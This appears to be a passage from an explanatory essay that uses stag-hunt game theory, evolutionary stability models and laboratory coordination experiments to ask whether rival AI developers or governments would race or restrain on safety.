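Suppose that players sample ten plays and that the two sides' thresholds are 0.3 and 0.8. Three mistakes are enough to leave racing because they can tip the side with the lower threshold, while two are enough to leave restraint because they can tip the side with the higher one. These numbers are enough because a player exactly at its threshold is indifferent and may choose either action. Racing takes more mistakes to leave, so it is the stable convention. If the lower threshold falls to 0.1, one mistake is enough to leave racing, and restraint becomes the stable convention.

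Maruta and Okada extend Young's model to games with any number of players. To calculate the resistance, they start by finding the first player who would switch without making a mistake and counting the mistakes the others must have made before that. Suppose a hare is worth 0.35 of a share of the stag to each of three hunters, who sample 100 plays. A hunter will abandon the stag after seeing at least one companion desert in 65 of those plays, which takes 65 mistakes. The others can then follow without any more mistakes, because one deserter is enough to spoil the hunt.

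Switching from hares to the stag takes more mistakes. A hunter switches only after seeing both companions hunt the stag in the same 35 plays, which takes 70 mistakes. But each companion must also see the other two hunt the stag together in 35 plays, and the first hunter was still hunting hares during those plays. Establishing the stag hunt therefore takes at least 105 mistakes, for instance if all three hunt the stag by mistake in the same 35 plays. Since this is more than the 65 needed to switch from the stag to hares, hunting hares is the stable convention.

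By the same reasoning, with n hunters (three or more) and a hare worth x, it takes about (1 − x)k mistakes to leave the stag and nxk to leave the hare. In large samples, the stag is therefore the only stable convention when x is below 1/(n + 1), which is one quarter for three hunters. This is stricter than Carlsson and van Damme's limit of 1/n, while Harsanyi and Selten's definition selects the stag for three hunters even when x is 0.35. Under all three approaches, the larger the group, the less the hare must be worth for the stag to be selected.

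In some larger games, the method doesn't select a single equilibrium. Suppose four players get 10 each if all restrain, 9 each if all race and nothing otherwise. If one player keeps making the wrong choice, the other three get nothing whatever they do, so they may drift to the other equilibrium. The shift takes the same number of mistakes in either direction, and Maruta and Okada show that both equilibria can be stochastically stable in such a game if the equilibrium payoffs are close enough.

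### What the long-run share means

Both theorems describe the long-run share of time that a population spends at each equilibrium as mistakes become vanishingly rare. This share does not depend on where the population starts. Any sequence of mistakes is possible, so the population can get from any state to any other, and the long-run share is the same whether it began with universal restraint or universal racing.

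Over shorter periods, the starting point matters a great deal. In a 2015 survey, Young writes that in models of this type a norm usually persists for a long time, then gives way suddenly once enough people have changed for the rest to follow. He compares this with foot binding in China, which lasted for centuries and almost disappeared within a generation. A population that spends nearly all its time racing in the long run can still have long periods of restraint. When mistakes are rarer, these periods last longer but make up a smaller share of the total time.

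The theorems therefore don't predict that any particular pair of players will race. Suppose that a population using samples of ten has a firm convention of restraint, and that each player makes a mistake once in a thousand plays. Two players who meet tomorrow will see samples full of restraint, and the chance that both restrain is about 99.8 per cent. The same two players would almost certainly race in a population with the same payoffs but a record of racing.

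## Do the long-run results apply to a few rivals who race once?

The theorems about adaptive populations describe many players who meet repeatedly, with no time limit. An AI race involves perhaps two governments or half a dozen companies, and they may run it only once. Whether they would still end up racing depends on how much of the result comes from unlimited time, a large population, and the way the players learn and make mistakes.

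### Waiting times

Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, distinguish four time spans. In the short run, players stay close to where they started. In the medium run, they begin to respond to payoffs. In the long run, they may reach an equilibrium that depends on where they started. The fourth span, which they call the ultralong run, is the only one in which random shocks move the players between equilibria often enough for history not to matter. Stochastic stability describes this last period.

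The long-run outcome can take a very long time to arrive. Suppose that 100 players with the running payoffs all restrain, that everyone adjusts in every period, and that each player has a one-in-ten chance of mutating in each period. Racing takes over when 29 or more of them mutate in the same period, which happens about once in ten million periods. If a period is a day, that is about 29,000 years. With a mutation rate of one in a hundred, the wait is more than 10^33 periods. Switching from universal racing to restraint is harder still, because it takes 71 mutations.

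Each extra mutation required multiplies the wait by a large factor, and a larger population needs more mutations to switch equilibrium. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, note that the wait for the risk-dominant equilibrium therefore grows exponentially with population size when the error rate is constant. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, repeats Mailath, Kandori and Rob's example of the QWERTY keyboard. Many people consider it inefficient, but it has so many users that individuals switching independently are unlikely to displace it in any reasonable time.

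*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) showed that the wait is much shorter if players respond only to a few neighbours. Suppose companies are arranged in a circle and each competes only with the two beside it. If one neighbour races and the other restrains, a company gets 6.5 on average from racing and 5 from restraint, so it races. If two adjacent companies race by mistake, both therefore have reason to continue, their other neighbours join in, and racing can spread through the whole circle, whether it has 100 companies or 10,000. Two adjacent restrainers in a circle of racers soon switch back, because each still has a racing neighbour.

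Frequent mistakes also shorten the wait. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof study players who respond to two neighbours and two others picked at random. With the payoffs in the running example, their result implies that racing spreads quickly through a population of any size if players make mistakes more than 6.5 per cent of the time.

Every leading AI developer can watch all the others, so they don't resemble companies in a circle. Montanari and Saberi find in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games* that change is slow in well-connected networks and fast in poorly connected ones of low dimension, such as a line or a grid. An experiment reported in *Coordination and local interaction* (1998) also gives a reason for caution. Players around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium, but fixed groups of three quickly settled on the payoff-dominant one.

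Evolution is also quicker when it can move in small steps between intermediate steady states, as Ellison (2000) proved in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*. Weidenholzer retells Ellison's example of a mouse that becomes a bat after two mutations, the first of which gives it a flap of skin. Suppose each mutation has a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the creature with the flap can't survive, both mutations must happen together, which takes about a million generations. If it can survive, the change takes about two thousand generations, a thousand for each mutation.

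When everyone in a stag hunt plays against everyone else, the only stable outcomes are that everyone shows restraint or everyone races. A real AI race might also have stable outcomes in between. For example, rivals might agree to limit one dangerous kind of system, and each might have good reason to keep to the limit even if the wider race continues.

With few players, the wait for a shift between equilibria is short. In a group of ten that starts with universal restraint, three simultaneous mutations are enough to bring about racing, and at a mutation rate of one in ten this happens about once every 14 periods. Rivals could easily reconsider their policies 14 times in a race that lasts several years, even if it has only one winner. But in a group this small, it also takes few mutations to leave either equilibrium, and with only two players the number is the same for both.

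### Two players

Suppose A and B play the game repeatedly. In each period, one of them, picked at random, reconsiders its choice. It chooses the best reply to the other's current choice, except that with probability ε it chooses the wrong one.

- If both restrain, the player that reconsiders should go on restraining. With probability ε it races by mistake, and their choices no longer match.
- If both race, it should go on racing. With probability ε it restrains by mistake, and again their choices no longer match.
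- If their choices don't match, the next step depends on who reconsiders. The restrainer's best reply is to race, which leads to mutual racing. The racer's best reply is to restrain, which leads to mutual restraint. Each is equally likely to be picked.

Over a long time, the pair must enter each equilibrium as often as it leaves it. This gives two equations:

Time at restraint × ε = time mismatched × (1 − ε)/2

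Time at racing × ε = time mismatched × (1 − ε)/2

The right-hand sides are equal, so the pair spends as much time at restraint as at racing. If ε is 1 per cent, the pair spends 49.5 per cent of the time at each, and the players' choices differ for the remaining 1 per cent. The sizes of the payoffs make no difference as long as the game is a stag hunt, because each player has only one opponent. A single mistake by that opponent changes everything the player responds to, whether q* is 5/7 or 1/7.

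Adding a third player breaks the tie. In the table below, each player plays the running game against every other player, players reconsider one at a time, and the error rate is 1 per cent.

| Players | Mistakes needed to leave racing | Mistakes needed to leave restraint | Time at racing compared with time at restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 99 times as long |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 9,801 times as long |

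With three players, if one makes a mistake, each of the others faces one opponent who restrains and one who races. Half is below the 5/7 of opponents who must restrain for restraint to be the better choice, so one racer can end mutual restraint, but one restrainer can't end mutual racing. If all mistakes are equally likely, the number of players therefore matters a great deal, and a race between two governments may turn out differently from one between three companies.

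### When costly mistakes are rarer

A government is probably less likely to make a mistake that lowers its payoff by 5 than one that lowers it by 2. The logit rule, which the economist Lawrence Blume applied to these games in 1993, is based on this assumption. If the better choice has a payoff d higher than the worse one, a player's odds of making the better choice are e^(βd) to 1. The number β measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows mistakes become rare.

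A player that leaves mutual restraint alone loses 2, and one that leaves mutual racing alone loses 5. At β = 1, the player that reconsiders makes the first mistake about 12 per cent of the time and the second about 0.7 per cent of the time. Putting these probabilities into the equations for two players gives:

Time at racing / time at restraint = e^(5β) / e^(2β) = e^(3β)

At β = 1, the pair races 94 per cent of the time and restrains 5 per cent of the time, a ratio of about 20 to 1. The ratio is about 400 to 1 at β = 2 and 1.35 to 1 at β = 0.1, when both players choose almost at random.

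For any symmetric stag hunt, the exponent is β[(P − S) − (R − T)]. Racing prevails when P − S is larger than R − T, which is the test for risk dominance. So the risk-dominant equilibrium can prevail between just two players who aren't part of a population. Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, credits Blume with proving that logit errors favour the risk-dominant equilibrium on any network of players, and with describing how uniform errors can leave more than one equilibrium stable.

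With two equal players, the result depends only on which equilibrium they are more likely to leave by mistake, not on the exact logit formula. If the player that reconsiders errs 10 per cent of the time under mutual restraint and 5 per cent of the time under mutual racing, the pair spends about twice as long in mutual racing as in mutual restraint.

When the players are unequal, the answer can depend on the scale of their payoffs. In *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, Ille assumes that players make fewer mistakes when they have more to lose, and finds that the usual prediction holds in symmetric games but may fail in others. In the earlier example, player 1 loses 7 by leaving mutual restraint and 3 by leaving mutual racing, while player 2 loses 2 and 8, so racing is risk dominant. Racing also prevails when logit errors are rare, because the smallest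 loss from a mistake that ends restraint is 2, while the smallest loss from one that ends racing is 3.

Multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten raises its losses to 20 and 80. Racing is still risk dominant, but restraint prevails because the smallest loss from a mistake that ends restraint is now 7, while the smallest loss from one that ends racing is still 3. Under the logit rule, a player with larger payoffs is more careful. Applying the rule to the United States and China would require knowing how careful each government is, as well as what each stands to lose.

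### When dissatisfied players experiment more

A mutation can also be an experiment, and players may experiment more when they are doing badly. In the running example, each player gets 5 when both race and 10 when both restrain, so players have more reason to look for something better when both are racing. If the player that reconsiders tries the other choice 10 per cent of the time under mutual racing and 5 per cent of the time under mutual restraint, the two-player result reverses, and the pair spends about twice as long restraining as racing.

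The economists James Bergin and Barton Lipman made this objection in 1996. They showed that for any strict Nash equilibrium, some pattern of mutation rates will select it, as Norman (2003) explains in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. Weidenholzer gives an example with 101 players, where it takes 40 mutations to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium and 60 to leave it. But if players at the other, better equilibrium mutate with probability ε² instead of ε, those 40 mutations are as unlikely as 80 ordinary ones, and the better equilibrium prevails.

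One response is to explain where mistakes come from. Newton (2008) reports in *Coalitional stochastic stability* that Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull assumed players can make an effort to avoid mistakes, and make more effort when a mistake would lower their payoff more. They recovered Young's results under conditions that keep error rates within the same order of magnitude. Norman reports that Blume later recovered them for a large class of error patterns that meet a symmetry condition.

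Neither account of mistakes fits an AI race perfectly. A developer that slows down alone has usually decided to do so, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run in 2026. Deliberate choices should be rarer when the developer stands to lose more by them, which favours racing. But developers, unlike players who err at random, also have reasons to experiment with restraint, such as fear of an accident or the hope that others will follow. If those reasons are strong enough, lone restraint could be more common than lone racing would be under an agreement.

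### Copying, muddling and moving together

So far, players have made the best reply to what others are doing, but players who copy success can behave quite differently. In a 1996 model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, a population splits into random pairs in each round, and players copy whichever choice has earned more. Weidenholzer gives a simpler version in which they copy the single highest earner. If 100 players are racing and two restrain by mistake, those two may be paired with each other. Each then gets 10, the highest payoff in the game, and everyone who reconsiders copies them. Ending universal restraint takes at least 50 mistakes, because as long as two restrainers are paired with each other, they are the highest earners. Universal restraint, the payoff-dominant equilibrium, therefore prevails.

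Weidenholzer states this result for populations of six or more, and it reverses when there are only two players. A lone racer gets 8 and its rival gets 0, so a rival that copies the higher earner starts racing too. One mistake therefore ends mutual restraint, while ending mutual racing takes two simultaneous mistakes. Successful restraint can't spread by example because there is no other pair to copy it. Two governments that judge their policies by who is ahead would race even if each would do better by matching the other's restraint.

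Oechssler (1993), in *Competition Among Conventions*, describes another way for efficient conventions to prevail. Players live in towns with different conventions and can move to the town where they expect to earn most, so they leave towns with worse conventions. The United States and China can't leave each other for better-behaved rivals, so this mechanism can't help them.

Binmore and Samuelson's players are "muddlers", who occasionally compare a recent payoff, which is partly luck, with a fixed aspiration instead of looking for a best reply. If the payoff falls short, the player drops its strategy and usually copies someone picked at random. A population of muddlers can leave an equilibrium after a single mutation, because chance can then spread the new strategy, so the waits are shorter than when many players must mutate together. Muddlers sometimes settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium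 even when the other one is risk dominant. But Binmore and Samuelson also find conditions under which the learning rules that would themselves survive evolution favour the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Players may also change course together. Two racers each gain 5 if they both switch to restraint at once. Newton (2008) assumes that such joint moves are rare, but far more common than lone mistakes. Under this assumption, the payoff-dominant equilibrium prevails in a stag hunt. In the two-player model with uniform errors, if the two sides also switched from racing to restraint together as often as one of them made a lone mistake, they would spend about three times as long restraining as racing.

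When joint moves are less dominant than this, the result depends on how common they are. In Young's sampling model with the running payoffs, Newton's formula implies that restraint prevails if the probability of a joint move is at least ε^(2/5), where ε is the probability of a lone mistake. If lone mistakes occur once in a thousand plays, joint moves must occur at least about once in 16 for restraint to prevail.

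Newton thinks the case for including joint moves is strongest in small populations whose members communicate well. Joint moves suit an AI race between a few companies or governments better than independent errors do. However, players in the model always carry out the moves they agree on, and Aumann doubted that they would.

Real players may follow a mixture of rules. Newton's 2018 paper proves that if every rule leans towards the same choice, such as racing, then everyone making that choice remains stochastically stable under any mixture of the rules. Roughly, a rule leans towards racing if a player in any given situation is at least as likely to switch to racing as they would be to switch to restraint in the mirror image, where all the racers restrain and all the restrainers race. With the running payoffs, best replies lean towards racing but joint moves lean towards restraint, so the theorem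 doesn't cover players who do both.

### Evolutionary models of the AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies these methods directly to AI. It models a race over multiple development rounds. In each round, a developer can follow safety precautions or ignore them. Precautions cost money and slow development, so a developer that ignores them moves s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that ignores precautions throughout has a probability p of suffering a disaster that wipes out its gains.

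Han and colleagues consider three strategies: always playing safe, always playing unsafe, and starting safe then copying the other developer's last move. They simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs, tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally try a different strategy.

If developers can win the prize soon, it outweighs everything they earn along the way. Both sides do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But the population learns to be safe only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), a threshold that Han and colleagues derive from risk dominance. If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone and argue that regulators should intervene there.

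The dilemma zone contains two different games. If we leave out the small gains and costs of each round and set R to 10, the payoffs for s = 1.5 are as follows.

| Risk of disaster | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 24 | 12 | 0 | Racing is better for both |
| 50% | 10 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 | Stag hunt, racing risk dominant |
| 85% | 10 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0 | Stag hunt, restraint risk dominant |

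The game becomes a stag hunt when the risk reaches 67 per cent. Below that level, regulators who want safe development would have to change the payoffs, but between 67 and 78 per cent, giving each developer confidence in the other could be enough.

These percentages are high because a disaster does little harm in this model. The unsafe developer only loses its winnings, which leaves it about as badly off as a developer that lost the race. The LessWrong model assumed that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that a catastrophe is nine times worse than losing. Restraint became risk dominant there at 18 per cent. Han and colleagues' boundaries are therefore a poor guide to a race that could end in catastrophe for everyone.

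They also depend on the size of the population. With Z players who all use either the safe or the unsafe strategy, Han and colleagues' formulas imply that safety prevails when:

(Z − 2)(R − P) > Z(T − S)

In a large population, this is the usual test for risk dominance. With 100 players and s = 1.5, safety prevails only if the risk is above 78 per cent. With four players, the threshold rises to 87 per cent. With two, even a risk of 99 per cent isn't enough, because an unsafe developer still earns more on average than its safe rival, and the rival copies it.

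Han and colleagues report that the dilemma zone also grows when more teams compete in each race, since it becomes more likely that at least one will be unsafe. If the prize is a long way off, the safe strategies prevail over a much wider range, and regulators may sometimes need to encourage developers to take more risks. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled the same race on networks of up to 1,024 developers. A regular grid made little difference. Unsafe development became much less common on networks where a few developers had far more connections than the rest, and Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on these influential developers.

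The population in these models could stand for the many firms that sell AI products in many markets. Such firms compete repeatedly, see which competitors do well, and can copy their safety practices. The population is much harder to interpret in a single race for superintelligence, because the loser may have no later race in which to copy the winner. Even in a laboratory version of the race, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) distinguishes the model's predictions from individual decisions. Its evolutionary benchmark has 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 per cent unsafe play at low, medium and high risk, but these are shares of strategies in a population under selection and mutation.

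### A single encounter

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme derived risk dominance in 1993 for a game played only once, by assuming that players have small private doubts about the payoffs. Suppose each government has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how much racing pays. If its estimate is high enough, it races whatever it expects its rival to do. A government with a slightly lower estimate knows that its rival may have one of those high estimates and be certain to race, so it races too, and the same reasoning applies to the next estimate down. At the other end, a government whose estimate is low enough always restrains, which makes restraint the better choice at slightly higher estimates. The two chains of reasoning meet at the risk-dominance boundary, where a government thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own, so it gives the rival an even chance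 of restraint and is indifferent between its choices. The argument fails if both governments know the exact payoffs and each knows that the other does. It can also fail if players learn too quickly about conditions that affect their payoffs. In *Inertial Coordination Games* (2024), they end up taking the risk-dominant action only if this learning is slow enough.

Stochastic stability is therefore weak evidence about a single AI race. The theorem describes long-run play, which the race won't have, and with two rivals and uniform errors it favours neither outcome. The comparison between losing 5 by restraining alone and losing 2 by racing alone is more robust. It favours racing when two equal players avoid mistakes that lead to large losses, and when two governments with private doubts meet only once. It can still give the wrong answer if the rivals have a history of restraint or can change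 course together. If S were 4 instead of 0, both arguments would favour restraint.

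## What do people and AI models do in stag-hunt experiments?

Economists test theories of equilibrium selection by paying people to play coordination games. In 1990, Russell Cooper and colleagues found that players often miss the equilibrium that is best for everyone. In 1992 they ran the first stag-hunt experiment, in which 30 subjects played 22 rounds and met every other player twice. The belief threshold q* was 0.8, so a player needed to be 80 per cent sure that the other would hunt the stag (the equivalent of restraint) before doing the same. When the players couldn't talk, they overwhelmingly chose the hare (the equivalent of racing).

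Later experiments disagreed about how often this happens. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled the original data from eight experiments, with 970 subjects in all. They are Cooper's and those of Straub (1995), Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), Duffy and Feltovich (2002), Schmidt and colleagues (2003), Dubois and colleagues (2012) and Feltovich and colleagues (2012). The pooled data leave out sessions in which subjects could talk or kept the same partner throughout.

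The original payoffs vary widely, so the table below rescales every game to R = 10 and P = 5, as in the running example. This doesn't change q*, and it leaves only T and S to compare. The table combines experiments with equivalent payoffs into one row. The last two columns give the share of subjects who chose stag in round 1 and in round 8, the last round that all the experiments reached.

| q* | T | S | Experiments | Subjects | Partners | Round 1 | Round 8 |
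|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 5 | 2.5 | Straub | 10 | New each round | 90% | 100% |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0 | Feltovich | 96 | Random | 91% | 96% |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0 | Schmidt, Straub | 90 | New each round | 69% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 9 | 3 | Straub | 10 | New each round | 90% | 90% |
| 0.69 | 5 | −6 | Feltovich | 90 | Random | 73% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | −2.5 | Schmidt | 40 | New each round | 47% | 20% |
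| 0.75 | 5 | −10 | Duffy, Schmidt, Straub | 110 | New each round | 60% | 56% |
| 0.75 | −5 | −40 | Clark | 20 | New each round | 50% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 9.5 | 3.2 | Battalio, Dubois | 128 | Random | 75% | 71% |
| 0.80 | 9 | 1 | Battalio | 64 | Random | 70% | 55% |
| 0.80 | 8.1 | −2.5 | Dubois | 128 | Random | 72% | 55% |
| 0.80 | 5 | −15 | Clark, Cooper, Straub | 80 | New each round, or each partner twice | 41% | 13% |
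| 0.80 | 0 | −35 | Battalio | 64 | Random | 53% | 31% |
| 0.88 | 8.3 | −6.7 | Clark | 40 | New each round | 52% | 0% |

In three of these games T is lower than P, so they aren't stag hunts in the strict sense. In those three, a player who hunts hares does worse if the other hunts the stag than if both hunt hares.

Hare is risk dominant in the eleven games with q* above one half, yet in eight of them most people chose stag in the first round. By round 8, most people chose stag in only six. People seem to start out somewhat drawn to the better outcome and then respond to what they see others do.

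That response is close to what the evolutionary models assume, in which stag should spread when the share choosing it is above q*. In nine of the games, the share choosing stag in round 1 was below q*, and in all nine it had fallen by round 8. In the other five, which started above q*, the share rose in three, stayed level in one and fell in one, where it had started only about four points above q*.

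The running example isn't in the table, but the closest game has T = 8.1 and S = −2.5. In that game, 55 per cent of players still chose stag in round 8. That is less than the 71 per cent that a player in the running example would need to expect to choose stag before choosing it too.

### A bigger reward or a smaller risk?

Raising R alone makes mutual restraint more rewarding, but it also lowers q* by increasing R − T, the gain from matching restraint. To isolate the reward's effect, an experimenter has to widen the gap between R and P while keeping R − T and P − S unchanged.

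Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen made this comparison in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*. All their games had q* of 0.8. In one pair of games, a wrong guess cost the same amount, but the gap between the two equilibria was about four times as wide in one game as in the other. They describe this difference in terms of risk, because a narrower gap with the same losses makes stag's payoffs vary more relative to hare's. Hare was much more common in the game with the narrower gap. In the pooled data, 75 per cent of subjects chose stag with the wide gap and 72 per cent with the narrow gap in round 1, but by round 8 the figures were 71 and 55 per cent. Half of the wide-gap subjects came from Battalio's experiment, which used an equivalent game.

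Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck also kept q* at 0.8. They wanted to know whether people learn to play a best reply more reliably when a wrong reply lowers their payoff more. Relative to both losses, the reward for mutual restraint (R minus P) was ten times as large in their middle game as in their harshest game. The share choosing stag was higher in the middle game, by 17 points in round 1 and 24 points in round 8.

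Lowering the risk had a much larger effect than raising the reward. In the games where T equals P, reducing the loss from restraining alone, P − S, from four times the gap to one times the gap lowers q* from 0.8 to 0.5. The share choosing stag rose from 41 to 69 per cent in round 1 and from 13 to 90 per cent in round 8. The round 8 increase of 77 points was about three times the effect of multiplying the reward by ten.

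The ratio is only rough, because different laboratories ran the two sets of games. Battalio's subjects met the same partners repeatedly, while most of the others got a new partner every round. Schmidt and colleagues varied payoff dominance and risk dominance separately, and their results don't suggest that the reward helps. Two of their games had q* of 0.75, but the gap between the equilibria, relative to the losses, was twice as wide in one. In the wide-gap game, only 20 per cent of subjects chose stag in round 8, compared with 56 per cent in the pooled data for the other. This difference could be chance, because the wide-gap game had only 40 subjects and the share choosing stag at the end of its four sessions ranged from 0 to 50 per cent.

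This evidence suggests that a larger shared reward increases restraint somewhat even when q* stays the same, contrary to best-reply invariance, but that the reward must grow very large to have the same effect as a moderate cut in risk. Jagau's finding that payoff dominance and risk dominance each have an independent effect supports this reading.

Raising all the stakes together seems to matter less. Dubois and colleagues also enlarged the reward and both losses in the same proportion. This didn't change how often people chose stag, but it made them more likely to play a best reply and more sensitive to earlier rounds.

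### Sixteen games at once

The eight experiments cover a narrow range of q*, which is between 0.67 and 0.8 in almost three quarters of their games. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in which 70 students at Brown University played sixteen games in each of fifteen rounds, always with a new partner. R was 90 and P was 60 in every game, while T and S varied. Each cell below gives q*, then the percentage of students who chose stag in round 1 and in round 15.

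| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 85** | 0.80: 60 → 50 | 0.86: 51 → 21 | 0.89: 39 → 11 | 0.91: 40 → 9 |
| **T = 65** | 0.44: 73 → 84 | 0.55: 56 → 36 | 0.62: 47 → 20 | 0.67: 44 → 10 |
| **T = 45** | 0.31: 84 → 96 | 0.40: 74 → 80 | 0.47: 59 → 40 | 0.53: 43 → 19 |
| **T = 25** | 0.24: 84 → 97 | 0.32: 81 → 96 | 0.38: 73 → 91 | 0.43: 63 → 57 |

The tipping point, q*, also predicted the direction of change well here, at least when stag started below it. In all seven games where the first-round share choosing stag was below q*, that share later fell. In the nine games where it started above q*, it rose in six and fell in three, including one where it had started almost 20 points above.

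Risk dominance alone did not reliably predict what subjects chose. Stag was risk dominant in half the games, yet in one of these (T = 45 and S = 20) only 40 per cent chose stag in the last round. In the game with T = 85 and S = 40, half the subjects chose stag although q* was 0.8.

Stag should have been easier to sustain in the game where T = 65 and S = 10 than in that last game, because the threshold is lower, at 0.67, but only 10 per cent of players were still choosing stag at the end. A player who hunts the stag alone loses 50 points in this game compared with hunting the hare, but only 20 in the last one. Two games with thresholds of about 0.44 show the same pattern. When the loss from hunting the stag alone was 20, 84 per cent chose stag in the last round, and when it was 50, 57 per cent did. The gain from hunting the stag together was also larger in the second game, which is why the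 threshold hardly moved, but this didn't make up for the larger loss.

In the last round of a typical game, raising S by 10 points increased the share choosing stag by an estimated 28 percentage points, while lowering T by 10 points increased it by about 15. In round 1 the effects were 10 and 5 percentage points. Across these games, the loss from choosing stag when the other player chooses hare equals, on average, the loss from choosing hare when the other player chooses stag. The two changes should therefore have had about the same effect if only q* mattered. People apparently give more weight to the loss from choosing stag alone than to the gain from matching a player who chooses stag.

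In the eight earlier experiments the order was reversed, and a change in R − T had more than twice the effect of an equal change in P − S. The results may not really conflict, because P − S was much larger than R − T in most of those games, and q* is more sensitive to the smaller of the two.

Risk aversion doesn't explain the results. In another set of sessions, points increased a player's chance of winning $35 instead of being converted directly into money, which should remove any effect of risk aversion. Players behaved nearly the same way.

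### Why the same game can turn out differently

Groups playing the same game often ended up with very different shares of stag choices. In the pooled data, when q* was 0.75 and T equalled P, by round 8 nobody was choosing stag in some sessions and everybody was in others. In the sixteen-game experiment, the share of stag choices in the game with T = 25 and S = 10 rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another. One would expect this if early accidents push a small group to either side of a tipping point.

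How often the same people meet is part of the explanation. Battalio's sessions had eight subjects and 75 rounds, so each pair met about eleven times. Clark and Straub never let a pair meet twice. Dal Bó and colleagues find that among games with q* of 0.8, stag was more common in experiments where pairs met more often. This is mildly good news about AI, because the same few governments and companies face each other repeatedly, but subjects in these games could play again without having lost much.

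Subjects also chose stag more often in one of the games when it was the only game they played. This game, with T = 65 and S = 20, has q* of 0.62. When it was one of sixteen games, the share choosing stag fell from 47 to 20 per cent. When other students played only that game, the share started higher and rose to a high level, even though hare was risk dominant. This may be because neighbouring games affect people's choices. In round 1 of the sixteen-game experiment, people were more likely to choose stag in a game if the games next to it on the screen were favourable to stag.

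In two further treatments, students could choose hare, stag or one of three levels in between, and any level was an equilibrium if both players chose it. Few students used the intermediate levels, and the balance between stag and hare was similar to that in the two-action games. If AI rivals behaved the same way, giving them the option of partial restraint would do little by itself to keep them from choosing either full restraint or none.

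The strongest evidence against a general drift towards the safer equilibrium comes from experiments in which people play a series of similar stag hunts. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) reported that efficient conventions emerged in this setting, and Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) replicated their main result, that any convention that emerged was the payoff-dominant one. Because the game changes slightly each time, players can't simply repeat what worked before and need a principle that covers every game. An obvious one is "choose what is best for both". AI developers also face a series of similar but never identical decisions, about successive models and risks, so these experiments may be a better analogy for them than a single game repeated without change.

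However, a convention may not survive a change in the type of game. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, had people play a repeated stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma with anonymous partners. A history of efficient play in the stag hunt didn't carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, although efficient play was possible there too. Inefficient play in the prisoner's dilemma didn't carry over to the stag hunt either. Rivals that raced under one set of payoffs might therefore be able to start afresh if the payoffs changed enough for both to notice.

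### Does talking help?

In the 1992 experiment, Cooper and colleagues also ran sessions in which players could announce their intentions. When both players made announcements, most pairs reached the stag equilibrium, even though players of the same game had almost always chosen hare without announcements. Announcements by only one player helped less.

This doesn't refute Aumann's argument about promises, which applies only when T is larger than P. T and P were equal in Cooper's game and in the stag hunt that Duffy and Feltovich used in 2002. In the 2002 experiment, some subjects heard what their partner intended to do, while others saw what the partner had done in the previous round. Both kinds of information made coordination more likely.

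Clark, Kay and Sefton, who found that some agreements were fragile, designed their games around the difference between T and P. In the table, T equals P in one of their games, is lower than P in another, and is higher than P in the third, where q* is 0.88. An AI race most likely has the third game's order of payoffs.

Gary Charness tested Aumann's conjecture in 2000 by varying whether players sent messages before or after choosing their moves. Messages greatly increased efficient play when sent before the choice, but had much less effect when sent after it. This supports Farrell's point that a promise is more believable if the speaker can still act on it. A government may thus be more credible if it announces a pause before committing its budget than if it does so while its data centres are already running.

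### From students to governments

The amounts at stake in these experiments were small. The Brown students earned about $34 on average, including a $10 fee for taking part. Someone who hunted the stag alone lost a few dollars and got another chance a minute later. A government that falls behind in AI may not get another chance, and nobody can tell from these games how it would weigh that risk.

Results also depend on who plays. Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014) describes an experiment in India by Benjamin Brooks, Karla Hoff and Priyanka Pandey, in which men played a stag hunt repeatedly. High-caste men were significantly less likely than low-caste men to coordinate on the efficient equilibrium. After trying for the stag and being let down by a partner, they were 29 percentage points less likely than low-caste men to keep trying. Both groups faced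 the same payoffs, so the difference must come from how the men understood the loss. Rydval and Ortmann (2005) studied the related question of whether players choose between equilibria by avoiding losses. If national pride works at all like caste status, a leader whose restraint was not reciprocated could be slow to show it again.

States and firms also differ from students in how they decide. They have advisers, can take months over a choice, and often know their rivals well. But the experimenter tells students the exact payoffs, which are the same for both players, while rival governments have to guess their own payoffs and each other's.

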